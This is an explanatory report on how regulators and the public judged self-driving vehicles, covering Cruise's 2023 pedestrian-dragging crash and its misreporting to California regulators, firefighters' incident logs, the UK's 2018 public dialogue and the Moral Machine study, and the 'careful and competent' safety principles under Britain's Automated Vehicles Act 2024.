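On the day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a district of narrow streets, and blocked traffic. Cruise first blamed poor phone connections caused by a music festival miles away, and later pedestrians. Within days, another car drove into wet concrete. On 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and sirens on, injuring the car's passenger. Cruise was asked to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, as Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023) reported, and it agreed. The fire-truck collision was included in the crash figures, but firefighters had been describing similar near misses since the spring.

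In the worst crash, at about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car had wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision, so it tried to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles an hour.

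When Cruise staff briefed officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) published. The lawyers concluded that staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they meant to play the full video and let officials see it for themselves. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

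The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. DMV officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and learned from another agency that the car had moved again. They received the full video on 13 October. Cruise staff say that the city's fire, police and transit departments saw the full video without trouble on 3 October. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

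The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm interviewed no regulators, however, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that its report contains nothing on General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

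On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars with nobody at the wheel, because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case also matters for crash statistics, because a simple count would include one crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman after it stopped. An outside check like the IIHS's would have relied on the company's own description. Cruise's silence is therefore a good reason for independent access to the vehicles' recordings, even if other companies report honestly.

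### Did the firefighters see it coming?

The log did not predict the October crash. No entry up to early June 2023 describes a car running over a person. The officers complained mostly about cars that stopped and would not move, whereas the avoidable harm in the October crash happened because the car moved.

According to one log entry, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape during a storm in March 2023 and caught a fallen tram wire on their roofs. The transit agency had already cut the power. The cars pulled the wire uphill for half a block, and the officer remarked that they had not recognised they were dragging it. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and again failed to respond properly to what it was dragging. The two faults may have had quite different technical causes, and an engineer reading the log in March could not have deduced the second from the first. But the entry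 was a reason to ask what the cars could detect after hitting something.

The log is also a poor guide to which company would crash more. Roughly a third of the entries up to early June 2023 concern Waymo, whose later record on injury crashes is much better than that of human drivers. KQED reported that the DMV's order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept expanding, and CPUC staff approved a larger service area in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025). Banning both companies in 2023 because of the log would have meant giving up a service that now appears to prevent injuries. The firefighters may still have been right about Waymo, because a car can be good at avoiding crashes and still block a fire station.

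### What changed in software and law

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their software so that they would stay still after a crash like the one in October. Cruise made the change after a serious injury, but the firefighters had wanted engineers to learn from incidents in which nobody was hurt.

Firefighters had also asked how to penalise a car with no driver. In May 2023, after a self-driving vehicle blocked an engine in its station, a senior officer wrote that the department should be able to issue a citation. A human driver in California who fails to give way to a fire engine is fined $490 and gets a point on their licence, but police had no driver to ticket when the car drove itself.

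Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, addressed several of these complaints with rules that apply from July 2026. Police can send a company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV. Companies must also provide an emergency phone line and a voice link in each vehicle, and must direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of a request from emergency officials. The two-minute limit is much shorter than many of the response times in the log, although a fire can double in size in one minute.

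### School buses and the freeway closure

People outside the companies have continued to report problems that do not show up in crash rates. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo changed its software, but the district recorded more cases, and Waymo issued a recall in December. The district's evidence was harder to dismiss as anecdote than San Francisco's because it came from cameras on the buses, which also film human drivers' violations. Its staff also knew the reason for the rule, which is that a child getting off a bus may step straight into the road.

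The freeway dispute of November 2026 began in a similar way. Fortune reported that month that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure in California, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. The state barred its cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

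Waymo's main crash comparison would not have shown this problem, because it leaves out freeways and there were no collisions. In 2023 the commission expanded service despite reports of cars entering closed streets and emergency scenes, but in 2026 state officials acted on such incidents before anyone was hurt. The later evidence was easier to act on because it concerned a few identifiable events that state officers had seen themselves.

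### What other road users notice

Fire departments and school districts have procedures for recording incidents, but most other road users don't. Researchers have to ask them, and their answers depend heavily on the questions.

Pittsburgh's transport department surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in 2021, after companies had tested self-driving vehicles in the city for years. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) reanalysed the answers. Among car owners, the 153 people most familiar with technology gave the vehicles an average safety score of 4.0 out of 5, while the 66 who were not familiar with it at all gave them 2.8. This pattern fits the deficit model, though a single survey cannot confirm the model. People also felt more comfortable where cyclists and pedestrians had separate facilities.

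An engineer cannot tell from scores like these what to fix. A cyclist might give a low score because a vehicle passed too close or because of a news story. The Pittsburgh survey has about 20 times as many respondents as the San Francisco log has reports, but one officer's account of a car driving through caution tape identifies a specific fault.

In *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues (2022) interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers, whom they call "ground-level experts". The truck drivers covered around 100,000 kilometres a year. All nine raised safety, but the truck drivers mentioned bad weather seven times and the Uber and Lyft drivers only once. The Uber and Lyft drivers talked more about conversation and human intuition.

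The drivers also rejected a claim, made by institutional experts in earlier interviews, that driving jobs are unsatisfying and unhealthy and that losing them could therefore be a good thing. People who do a job know better than officials whether they find it satisfying, though not necessarily whether it harms their health. The drivers also had a stake in the answer, since the technology threatens their income. Dubljević and colleagues propose that policymakers take drivers' views seriously, but not that drivers have the final word. The interviews took place between December 2019 and March 2020, so they are better evidence about driving than about how today's robotaxis behave.

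Users of partly automated cars have first-hand experience of how a machine drives. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who had owned cars with driver assistance for at least six months, 12 of them Teslas. One driver's car tried to stop in the middle of the road at the crest of a hill. Another driver's car swerved round a deer but drove through potholes and large boxes, and a third reported that his car avoided only objects that looked like cones. Several had learned not to use the system in some places, such as streets crowded with tourists.

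The drivers' explanations were less dependable than their observations, as with the fire officer who thought the cars had grown more aggressive. One driver believed that the system stopped working on empty stretches of road because it needed more to look at. He may have been right, but he had no way to check. His observation is useful even if his theory is wrong, because an engineer with the car's data could find the true cause. The drivers had no effective way to send such observations to the manufacturers, which mostly collected data from the cars without asking the drivers what had happened.

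## Britain's public dialogue and the Moral Machine: two ways of asking the public

San Francisco's firefighters reported on self-driving vehicles that were already obstructing them. The British government consulted its public in autumn 2018, when hardly anyone there had encountered such a vehicle, so that people's views could inform the rules before the vehicles arrived. That same autumn, an international team of researchers published the results of the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people had chosen whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. The two exercises asked lay people about the same technology but produced very different accounts of what they care about.

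### How the dialogue worked

The British exercise was a deliberation. An earlier one, the subject of the Department for Transport's *Future Roads* (2018), had covered road technologies more broadly. For the new exercise, the department worked with Sciencewise, a government programme that supports public dialogue on science, and hired the consultancy Traverse, which brought in researchers from University College London. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, reports the results. (CAV stands for connected and automated vehicle.)

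Traverse recruited about 30 people in each of Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes, using quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and social class. Recruiters mentioned only "the future of transport", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in self-driving vehicles. The three sessions took an evening, a full day and a half-day over about two months, and 158 people attended at least two of them.

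At the evening session, participants were introduced to the subject and gave their first impressions. On the full day, they questioned engineers, academics and officials, and then considered three imagined futures in which self-driving vehicles were rare, shared the road with conventional ones, or made up nearly all traffic. Each person judged these futures by five concerns, such as affordability or enjoyment of driving, chosen from a list of 33. At the last session, they discussed sharing vehicles and wrote principles for introducing the technology.

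People in three of the places also tried the technology. Those in Milton Keynes rode in a pod at ten miles an hour, and all but one of the Millbrook participants rode round a test track in a highly automated car with a safety driver. In Leeds, nine people used a simulator. The rides hardly changed their views on the main themes, but they made some people think fully automated roads were further away than they had assumed.

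### How views moved

Participants voted on the same questions before the first session and after each one.

| Expected effect | Before | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for society | 127 of 154 | 99 of 154 | 98 of 148 | 109 of 150 |
| Positive for them and their family | 124 of 154 | 85 of 153 | 96 of 147 | 93 of 150 |

These counts, from McCool's appendices, seem to contradict the deficit model, because people learned more and ended up less positive than they began. But the first questionnaire listed driver-assistance features, such as lane assist and automated parking, just before the question about the effects of "this technology". Some people may have been approving of lane assist, and the fall after the first evening may partly reflect that they had learned what the question was about. From the first evening to the last session,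 views of the technology's effect on society became slightly more positive. About half the participants never changed their vote on that question.

Many people arrived anxious about who would be to blame for a crash, and information did ease this worry. Some met specialists who explained that Parliament had already passed a law on insurance and that the vehicle's own data would show what had happened. These people were mostly reassured, while those who had no such conversation stayed worried. The specialists had less to offer on other subjects. They could not say exactly how the vehicles would cope with narrow rural lanes, so that concern remained.

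Answers also prompted new questions. For example, after one discussion of a central system for controlling the vehicles, participants began to worry about what would happen if it failed.

Participants' views on what would most ease their concerns also changed. After the second session, 39 of 149 people chose being able to take control of the vehicle, and 9 chose regulation by a government body. After the third, 29 of 151 chose control and 20 chose regulation. The number choosing transparent testing rose from 13 to 20. This looks like a move from personal control towards public oversight, but the organisers had just asked people to write their principles as messages to the government, which probably encouraged it.

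### What participants wanted

Most participants were willing to see self-driving vehicles introduced if certain conditions were met. Safety came first, and they did not think it was enough for the vehicles to be safer on average. They wanted to understand the new dangers, such as hacking or a car that stops responding, and wanted independent tests before the vehicles went on sale. One person in Millbrook accepted that the industry would learn from accidents but did not want those accidents to involve their own family.

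Participants also wanted control over how they travelled. Drivers feared losing the freedom to set off at any moment or choose their own route, and most people opposed any rule that would force them to give up driving. They never agreed on whether passengers should be able to take over the driving. Some thought this was essential, but others pointed out that a passenger might be asleep, drunk or unlicensed.

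Participants became more hopeful and more specific about access. By the last session, 72 of 149 thought people with mobility problems would benefit most, up from 52 after the second. But they had also realised that a driverless car has nobody to help a passenger in and out. They expected companies to serve cities long before the countryside, and wanted fares that people on low incomes could afford.

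Participants thought job losses were likely, as part of a wider trend towards automation, and wanted the government and the companies to pay for retraining. A Glasgow participant wanted the country to "avoid what happened to the miners". Participants thought manufacturers should be responsible for crashes caused by their vehicles, and owners for maintenance. They did not trust companies to put safety before profit, and some doubted that the government was willing to make them do so, so participants asked for a new oversight body.

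The organisers' choices influenced these results. They dropped a question about the government's role in developing the technology to make room for one about sharing vehicles, a topic that interested policymakers more than participants. Few of the specialists worked on social effects, and participants were sceptical of what the specialists said about them. Participants may also have been unusually interested in transport.

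Participants were still free to question the purpose of developing self-driving vehicles. Some asked why the country needed them at all, or thought the money would do more good in ordinary public transport. Many assumed the technology would come whatever they thought of it, and wanted a say in how it was introduced.

### Forty million choices

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 such choices. The pictures varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

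*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally and people of higher social status. Preferences also differed between regions, and respondents in a group of mostly Asian countries favoured the young less strongly.

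The researchers measured each preference by subtracting the chance of sparing one kind of person from the chance of sparing the other. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points in favour of the young. Since each of these choices spared one group and killed the other, about three in four spared the younger people.

The Moral Machine's sample was enormous but not representative. Of those who gave their details, most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The sample's size makes the estimates precise for people who visited the website, but it doesn't correct for how they differed from the wider public.

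Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* sets out the case for asking such questions. Even if these crashes never happen, the software needs some rule for them, and someone has to choose it before the vehicles go on sale around the world. Manufacturers and regulators also have to be consistent without causing public outrage or putting buyers off. Awad and colleagues thought that people would refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they found repugnant, although they did not think that public preferences should settle the rules.

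### What a forced choice leaves out

A German government commission had already rejected one of the Moral Machine's main results. The commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, so a car that spared a child because she was a child would break the rule. Germany's 2021 law on self-driving vehicles includes the prohibition. The commission and the website's visitors agreed on much else, since the guidelines allow software to reduce the number of injuries in general and place human life above animals and property.

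The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because visitors to the website could not choose to ignore age. When Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the great majority wanted the vehicles to treat people equally, whatever their age, sex or status.

Both results can be true. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 people think age should not matter and 20 would always spare the young. If all of them must choose between a child and a pensioner, and two-thirds of the 80 break the tie by picking the child, then 73 of the 100 spare the young. That is close to the proportion on the website, although most of the group thinks age should not matter. Choosing equal treatment also avoids a painful decision, so Bigman and Gray's result may overstate how firmly people hold to it. But the result does show that the Moral Machine could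 not distinguish a belief that young lives matter more from a choice made only to break a tie.

The same question came up in the British workshops, where a Leeds participant who had seen a television programme on the subject asked whether a car would choose an old person or a child. The groups did not spend long on it, and many people disliked the idea of programming cars to put some lives before others. Stilgoe, a University College London researcher who helped design and run the dialogue, recalled that participants quickly saw that more was at issue than safety and such dilemmas. They wanted to know how the vehicles would change their lives.

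Professionals do not agree about the dilemmas either. *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports interviews with 46 experts involved in developing, deploying or regulating self-driving vehicles. The title captures one reaction to the idea of a car deciding to kill, but opinions were mixed. The experts thought that humans would ultimately be responsible for what the car did in a collision, and that its decisions would lack human intuition and emotion, but some still preferred to leave life-and-death decisions to the car. *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (Stilgoe and Mladenović, 2022) describes a senior technology executive at a 2018 conference who thought the main question for regulators was whether "we kill the nun or the baby".

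Stilgoe and Mladenović consider this a distraction because it assumes that the rules inside the car are the ones that matter, when the public has more to gain from rules that govern the companies. Their best example is the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They blame managers' and engineers' choices about acceptable safety, including how to set the software's balance between false alarms and missed dangers. A car that brakes for every plastic bag is uncomfortable and may be hit from behind, but ignoring doubtful objects may lead it to hit a person. That balance distributes danger among road users on every trip, and the Moral Machine gave visitors no chance to comment on it.

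Crash ethics still matters despite this criticism. When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room makes the cyclist safer but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. Someone has to decide how much extra risk the car's passengers should bear for the cyclist's sake, and public views are relevant to that decision. But the useful question is about small changes in probability for strangers whose ages the car does not know, and the website's scenarios, with their certain deaths and labelled victims, are a poor guide to it.

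### The argument against seeking acceptance

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen, who both worked on the dialogue, used it and another large exercise to criticise the usual way of consulting people about new technology. Their paper *Rejecting acceptance* (2021) begins with a version of the deficit model that many governments and companies take for granted, in which greater public awareness of self-driving vehicles leads to acceptance, and acceptance leads to use.

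They first object that this model treats people as future users. Asking people whether they would ride in a self-driving vehicle doesn't capture the interests of someone who may lose a driving job to a robotaxi or pay taxes for the roads it needs. A citizen may also want the vehicles for disabled neighbours without wanting one personally.

Their second objection is that the model assumes the technology is already well defined. In 2018 nobody knew whether self-driving vehicles would mainly be private cars, taxis or buses, or whether they would need special lanes. If officials treat these matters as settled, they can only ask people how they feel about the result. They then count someone who asks for rural buses instead of city taxis as unconvinced, and her proposal has no effect on the plan.

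Stilgoe and Cohen conclude that dialogue can change established ideas about both the technology and the public if policymakers are open to it. They would judge a government by whether it makes policy "in dialogue" over time, rather than by whether it has held a good event. They helped to run the exercises they assess, so they had reasons to value the method, but they also say that a well-run dialogue achieves little if officials are not prepared to listen.

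There is evidence that people in authority do think in this way. Stilgoe and Mladenović describe an official who told a European Union expert group not to discuss whether automation was desirable or feasible, because the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, a study based on interviews with specialists, found similar attitudes in the field. One specialist thought that people might have to be told not to walk out in front of cars, and another spoke of "educating the public".

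### May a government want acceptance?

Governments campaign for seat belts and vaccines, and few people think every such campaign should be an open debate. If self-driving vehicles prevent injuries, governments have a similar reason to want people to accept them. Opposition can also harm people who took no part in it, such as a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver who would have taken a robotaxi if one had been available. Stilgoe and Cohen need to answer this objection.

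Whether a government should campaign for public acceptance of self-driving vehicles depends partly on timing. In 2018 no company had a safety record that could justify a campaign, so officials who sought acceptance then were asking people to trust the technology before there was enough evidence to justify that trust. Waymo's crash record since then is a much better justification, and correcting mistaken beliefs about that record is a proper role for government.

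A safety record cannot justify acceptance of everything else about the service, such as its fares or its effect on bus routes. The dialogue shows why this matters. McCool found that worries about jobs did not affect participants' interest in using the vehicles, and that environmental effects were unlikely to influence most people's choices. Yet participants wanted the government to prepare for job losses, and made this a condition of their support. Officials who wanted to know what citizens thought fair would have reason to act on that condition, but officials who only wanted people to use the vehicles would not, because participants would ride anyway.

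So the critique is right about what acceptance leaves out, but engagement aimed at acceptance can still teach officials something. Such research can show that women fear sharing a vehicle with a stranger at night, as the dialogue also found, and a company can then change its service. It is good at finding what puts customers off, but governments also need to know what people object to when they are not customers.

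### The GATEway trial

GATEway was a government-backed trial of driverless shuttles in Greenwich, south-east London. Members of the public could sign up online, attend workshops about their hopes and fears, ride in a shuttle, complete a survey about the journey and use a "rate my drive" tool. For *The Participatory, Communicative, and Organisational Dimensions of Public-Making*, McDowell-Naylor (2018) followed the project for more than two years as an ethnographer, watching its staff at work, interviewing people and collecting documents. He also observed officials at the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit responsible for the technology.

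He concludes that the public engagement was "highly managed and instrumental". It produced knowledge about the public that helped the government carry out a strategy it already had. He traces this through the forms of participation the project offered, the picture of the public that its staff encouraged in the media, and how assumptions about the public guided their decisions. His remedies include giving citizens a place on project boards.

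This is one researcher's interpretation of one trial, and some management is unavoidable when members of the public ride in experimental vehicles. A survey about a ride is a reasonable way to improve it. The important finding is that people could tell the project how the shuttle had braked, and even what they feared, but the project used their answers to carry out a plan whose aims were already fixed. McDowell-Naylor spent long enough inside the project to see this, but a participant probably could not have seen it.

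GATEway also shows that inviting people to talk is not enough to meet Stilgoe and Cohen's standard, which requires that participants' answers could have changed something. Its workshops covered hopes and fears much as the later dialogue did.

### What reached policy

The consultancy 3KQ officially evaluated the dialogue. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019) follows the dialogue's influence up to August 2019, when the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles was drafting its strategy. The findings had gone into the draft. The evaluators expected them to change the strategy's wording, the way the centre explained its work and the guidance it gave companies, but to have little effect on the strategy's goals.

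| What participants wanted or showed | What followed by August 2019 |
|---|---|
| Proof of safety and security | The centre used the findings to support making both central to its future budget plans |
| Reluctance to share vehicles | A project to study why people share transport |
| Plain terms such as "self-driving" | An influence on official wording |
| Closer oversight of the industry | Plans to explain the centre's existing role more clearly |
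| Retraining for drivers | Nothing among the listed effects |

The fourth row is the most revealing because officials responded to distrust as if it were misunderstanding. Participants had asked for a new body because they doubted that the government would control the companies, and officials planned to make the centre's role clearer. The department's planning also contributed to the dialogue's weak effect. Its social research team ran the dialogue, while the centre that would use the results had less say in the questions. The evaluators recommended that future projects bring policymakers together at the start to identify what they need to know.

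A dialogue can also have effects that nobody can trace. Officials and engineers spent whole days listening to members of the public, and some told the evaluators that they had new thoughts about security, jobs and regulation. But Stilgoe noted that George Freeman, then a transport minister, stressed the positive when he wrote about the findings, and that they showed more than excitement.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later included some of what participants wanted. It makes a company answerable for how its vehicle drives itself and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the vehicle's driving. When the authorities consider a permit for a passenger service, they must also take into account what they would learn about serving older and disabled people. The match is weak evidence that the dialogue caused these provisions, because lawyers were already reviewing liability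 in 2018, and specialists told participants so at the workshops.

The Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, but the transport secretary authorises vehicles, so the Act does not create the independent regulator some participants had in mind. It contains no retraining scheme for drivers and no guarantee of a rural service. The dialogue did not settle how safe the vehicles must be, and the government held new public workshops on that question in 2026.

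## Britain's "careful and competent" standard: citizens' views in a safety rule

Participants in the 2018 dialogue did not think it was enough for self-driving vehicles to be safer on average. Parliament later set a stricter comparison than the average driver in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which measures the vehicles against "careful and competent" human drivers. The government has to turn that phrase into principles for approving or refusing a vehicle. It asked for evidence in 2025, mostly from organisations, and then commissioned workshops to learn how members of the public understood the phrase.

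### What the Act requires

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without the vehicles.

The second aim matters because robotaxis that drove as well as careful humans could still make the roads more dangerous if they drew passengers away from buses.

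The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, but the Act does not require ministers to consult the public directly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement, and the government cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until they do. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

British courts already use the "careful and competent" standard to decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously, as the accident-prevention charity RoSPA explains in *Automated vehicles* (2025). Judges interpret it case by case, so it has no fixed numerical meaning. It is stricter than average driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and skilled drivers who don't always take care.

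It is hard to say how much stricter the standard is. Careful drivers are attentive as well as sober, so the gap is probably wider than the rough American figure of 1.7 times for sober drivers alone.

The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the last government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

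### What organisations told the government in 2025

The government's call for evidence ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses. Fifteen came from individuals and 65 from organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers. None of the organisations was listed as a university or a disability group, although participants in the 2018 dialogue had thought people with mobility problems would benefit most from self-driving vehicles. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, complained that it was difficult to comment without seeing a draft.

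Respondents disagreed about whether "careful and competent" was strict enough. Some thought it was a low target for machines that never get distracted, and implied that the government accepted today's deaths and serious injuries. Others thought it was realistic and would bring the safety benefits sooner. RoSPA called a careful human driver "a floor, not a ceiling" for self-driving vehicles. Several industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. But one industry body, ITS UK (2025), which represents transport technology companies, wanted developers to compare their vehicles with top human drivers.

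Respondents were more clearly split over near misses. Most of those who discussed incident reporting wanted companies to report near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Several industry respondents said such data is neither useful nor practical. One noted that nobody collects near misses for human drivers, so no comparison is possible. That is a good reason not to use the data to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers, but it can still reveal specific faults, as the San Francisco firefighters' log did.

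RoSPA went further and wanted reports from pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders as well as passengers. It argued that if people stop walking or cycling because they fear the vehicles, regulators should count that as harm. A crash rate would not capture this harm and might even fall, because fewer people would be walking or cycling near the vehicles.

Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, so that safety gains for some road users would not come at the expense of others. PACTS (2024), a road safety body that advises Parliament, reported that the government had already set out plans for such a principle in notes published alongside the Bill.

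These percentages come from a small, self-selected group, and the number of answers varied by question. The 85%, for example, is about 50 responses, most of them from organisations with a professional interest in the subject.

### Six workshops with the public

The workshops were meant to fill this gap. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the views of 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and a rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Two consultancies, DG Cities and Reed Mobility, wrote the report and held separate workshops in each place for drivers (45 people in total) and non-drivers (39).

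Participants discussed road safety, watched a video about self-driving vehicles and questioned an expert. They then judged driving scenarios against the benchmark and sorted safety evidence by how convincing they found each type. This deliberation was shorter than the 2018 dialogue. Before and after the workshop, participants answered an online survey on whether "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark.

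| Is it a reasonable benchmark? | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
| No | 17% | 11% |

The number of people who said yes rose from 33 to 61, while the number who were unsure fell from 39 to 14, so most of the new support seems to have come from people who had been unsure.

The 73% support was for the standard as the facilitators explained it. Many participants first took "careful and competent" to describe an ordinary driver. Facilitators then showed them a graph that ran from dangerous driving up to careful and competent driving, with the average driver below the top. People accepted the benchmark once they understood it was higher than average, and the researchers acknowledge that support may have been higher because of the graph than it would have been for the phrase alone.

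The researchers warn against treating the survey as a national poll, because the sample was small and not representative of the country. The shift from 38% to 73% is too large to be chance, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the workshop. The researchers also struggled to recruit rural non-drivers, who may have the most to gain from a self-driving service, because people without cars found it hard to get to the venue in Norwich.

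The deficit model gets some support, since learning a fact about the rule changed people's view of it. Casualty figures had less effect. Participants who already thought most people drove well found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who thought the opposite found it high. Only a few, mainly rural non-drivers, changed their minds about human drivers after seeing the figures.

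### What participants knew

When researchers asked what careful and competent driving was, people described behaviour such as anticipating hazards, leaving space, signalling clearly, staying calm and adjusting speed to the conditions. Urban drivers agreed that reaching the destination without incident was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. This is a sound objection to judging drivers only by their crashes, because serious crashes are so rare that someone can speed past a school every morning for years without hitting anyone.

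Participants who didn't drive saw more danger than those who did. Most drivers in all three places thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers agreed. They described frequent crashes and impatient motorists. This is useful lay knowledge, because someone waiting to cross a road may notice a near miss that the driver never sees. But it doesn't measure how common bad driving is, and some of the Leicester group themselves pointed out that people remember bad driving more vividly than good driving.

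Local knowledge also differed by area. Rural participants wanted vehicles that could reverse on single-track lanes, recognise horses and farm machinery, cope with blind bends and keep working safely if the phone signal dropped out. People in Leicester mentioned potholes and reading the body language of pedestrians and drivers. Organisations also raised horse riders and motorcyclists in the call for evidence, so specialists could learn about some rural hazards without the workshops, but residents could name the ones that mattered on their own roads.

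Some participants had relevant expertise from experience. A driving instructor of 22 years proposed an experienced instructor as the benchmark, and another person suggested the advanced driving test. The Dutch vehicle authority similarly compares automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

No participant wanted companies to set their own standards. After the workshops, the researchers asked which single type of evidence people would trust most.

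| Most trusted evidence that a vehicle is safe | People (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world collision, injury or death figures | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in rare or difficult situations | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Only 11 people chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, although that is the legal standard. Participants seem to have cared more about who does the checking than about which comparison the checkers use.

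Participants counted the Department for Transport and its agencies as independent because they do not profit from selling the vehicles. In the 2018 dialogue, some people doubted that the government was willing to control the companies. The transport journalist Christian Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, notes that ministers have repeatedly expressed enthusiasm for the technology. An official who wants the technology to succeed has less to gain from a false certificate than a manufacturer, but is not entirely neutral.

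### What participants did not know

Participants knew little about how often human drivers crash, although they sensed that the figures mattered. Many could not think about self-driving vehicles in general until someone had answered a specific question, such as what a passenger should do after a crash or how the vehicle would handle heavy snow.

Some of their trust was as poorly informed as other people's fear. One Leicester driver who knew very little about self-driving vehicles would have got into one at once, reasoning that a computer is "far more intelligent than a human". A non-driver in Stirling would have believed anything the government announced about safety, assuming that officials had done all the testing.

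Participants' most important misjudgement was about crashes. When the facilitators described a road incident, participants rarely accepted any excuse and assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Some rural drivers expected self-driving vehicles to "make no mistakes", though they accepted that other people's driving would still cause some crashes. The department considers zero collisions unrealistic. If the public thinks that careful drivers never crash, a vehicle that meets the standard will look like a failure the first time it hits someone. Officials would do well to explain in advance that such a vehicle can still crash, because the same explanation after a death will sound like an excuse.

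### The draft principles of June 2026

On 17 June 2026, the government published ten draft principles for consultation. It identified five themes in the responses to the call for evidence and in the workshops: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users, and road conditions. In the table, "both" marks the principles that fit these themes.

| Draft principle | What workshop participants said | Basis the government gives |
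|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Drivers and non-drivers wanted this; some rural drivers feared that rigid rule-following would frustrate others | Both |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times | Wanted smooth driving and no sudden braking | Both |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Drivers and non-drivers in all three places wanted anticipation | Both |
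| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Mentioned snow, fog, darkness and poor road surfaces | Both |
| 5. Behave predictably | Drivers wanted predictable driving and clear signals | Both |
| 6. Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group | Non-drivers felt unsafe today, but the workshop report records no request for such a rule | The Act and the fairness proposal in the call for evidence |
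| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | Mentioned cyclists, pedestrians, horses and motorcyclists | Both |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Rural drivers wanted vehicles to pull over | None stated |
| 9. Drive only within the limits of the design | Understood such limits and thought them important | A need specific to self-driving vehicles |
| 10. Suit the territory where the vehicle operates | Wanted proof that vehicles could handle local roads | A need specific to self-driving vehicles |

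The match is close, but the workshops probably added little new. Organisations had already listed the same five kinds of behaviour in 2025, and the fairness principle dates from at least 2024. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) made the modest claim to Parliament that the research "supports the development" of the statement. The workshops gave ministers evidence that ordinary people described good driving much as the organisations had.

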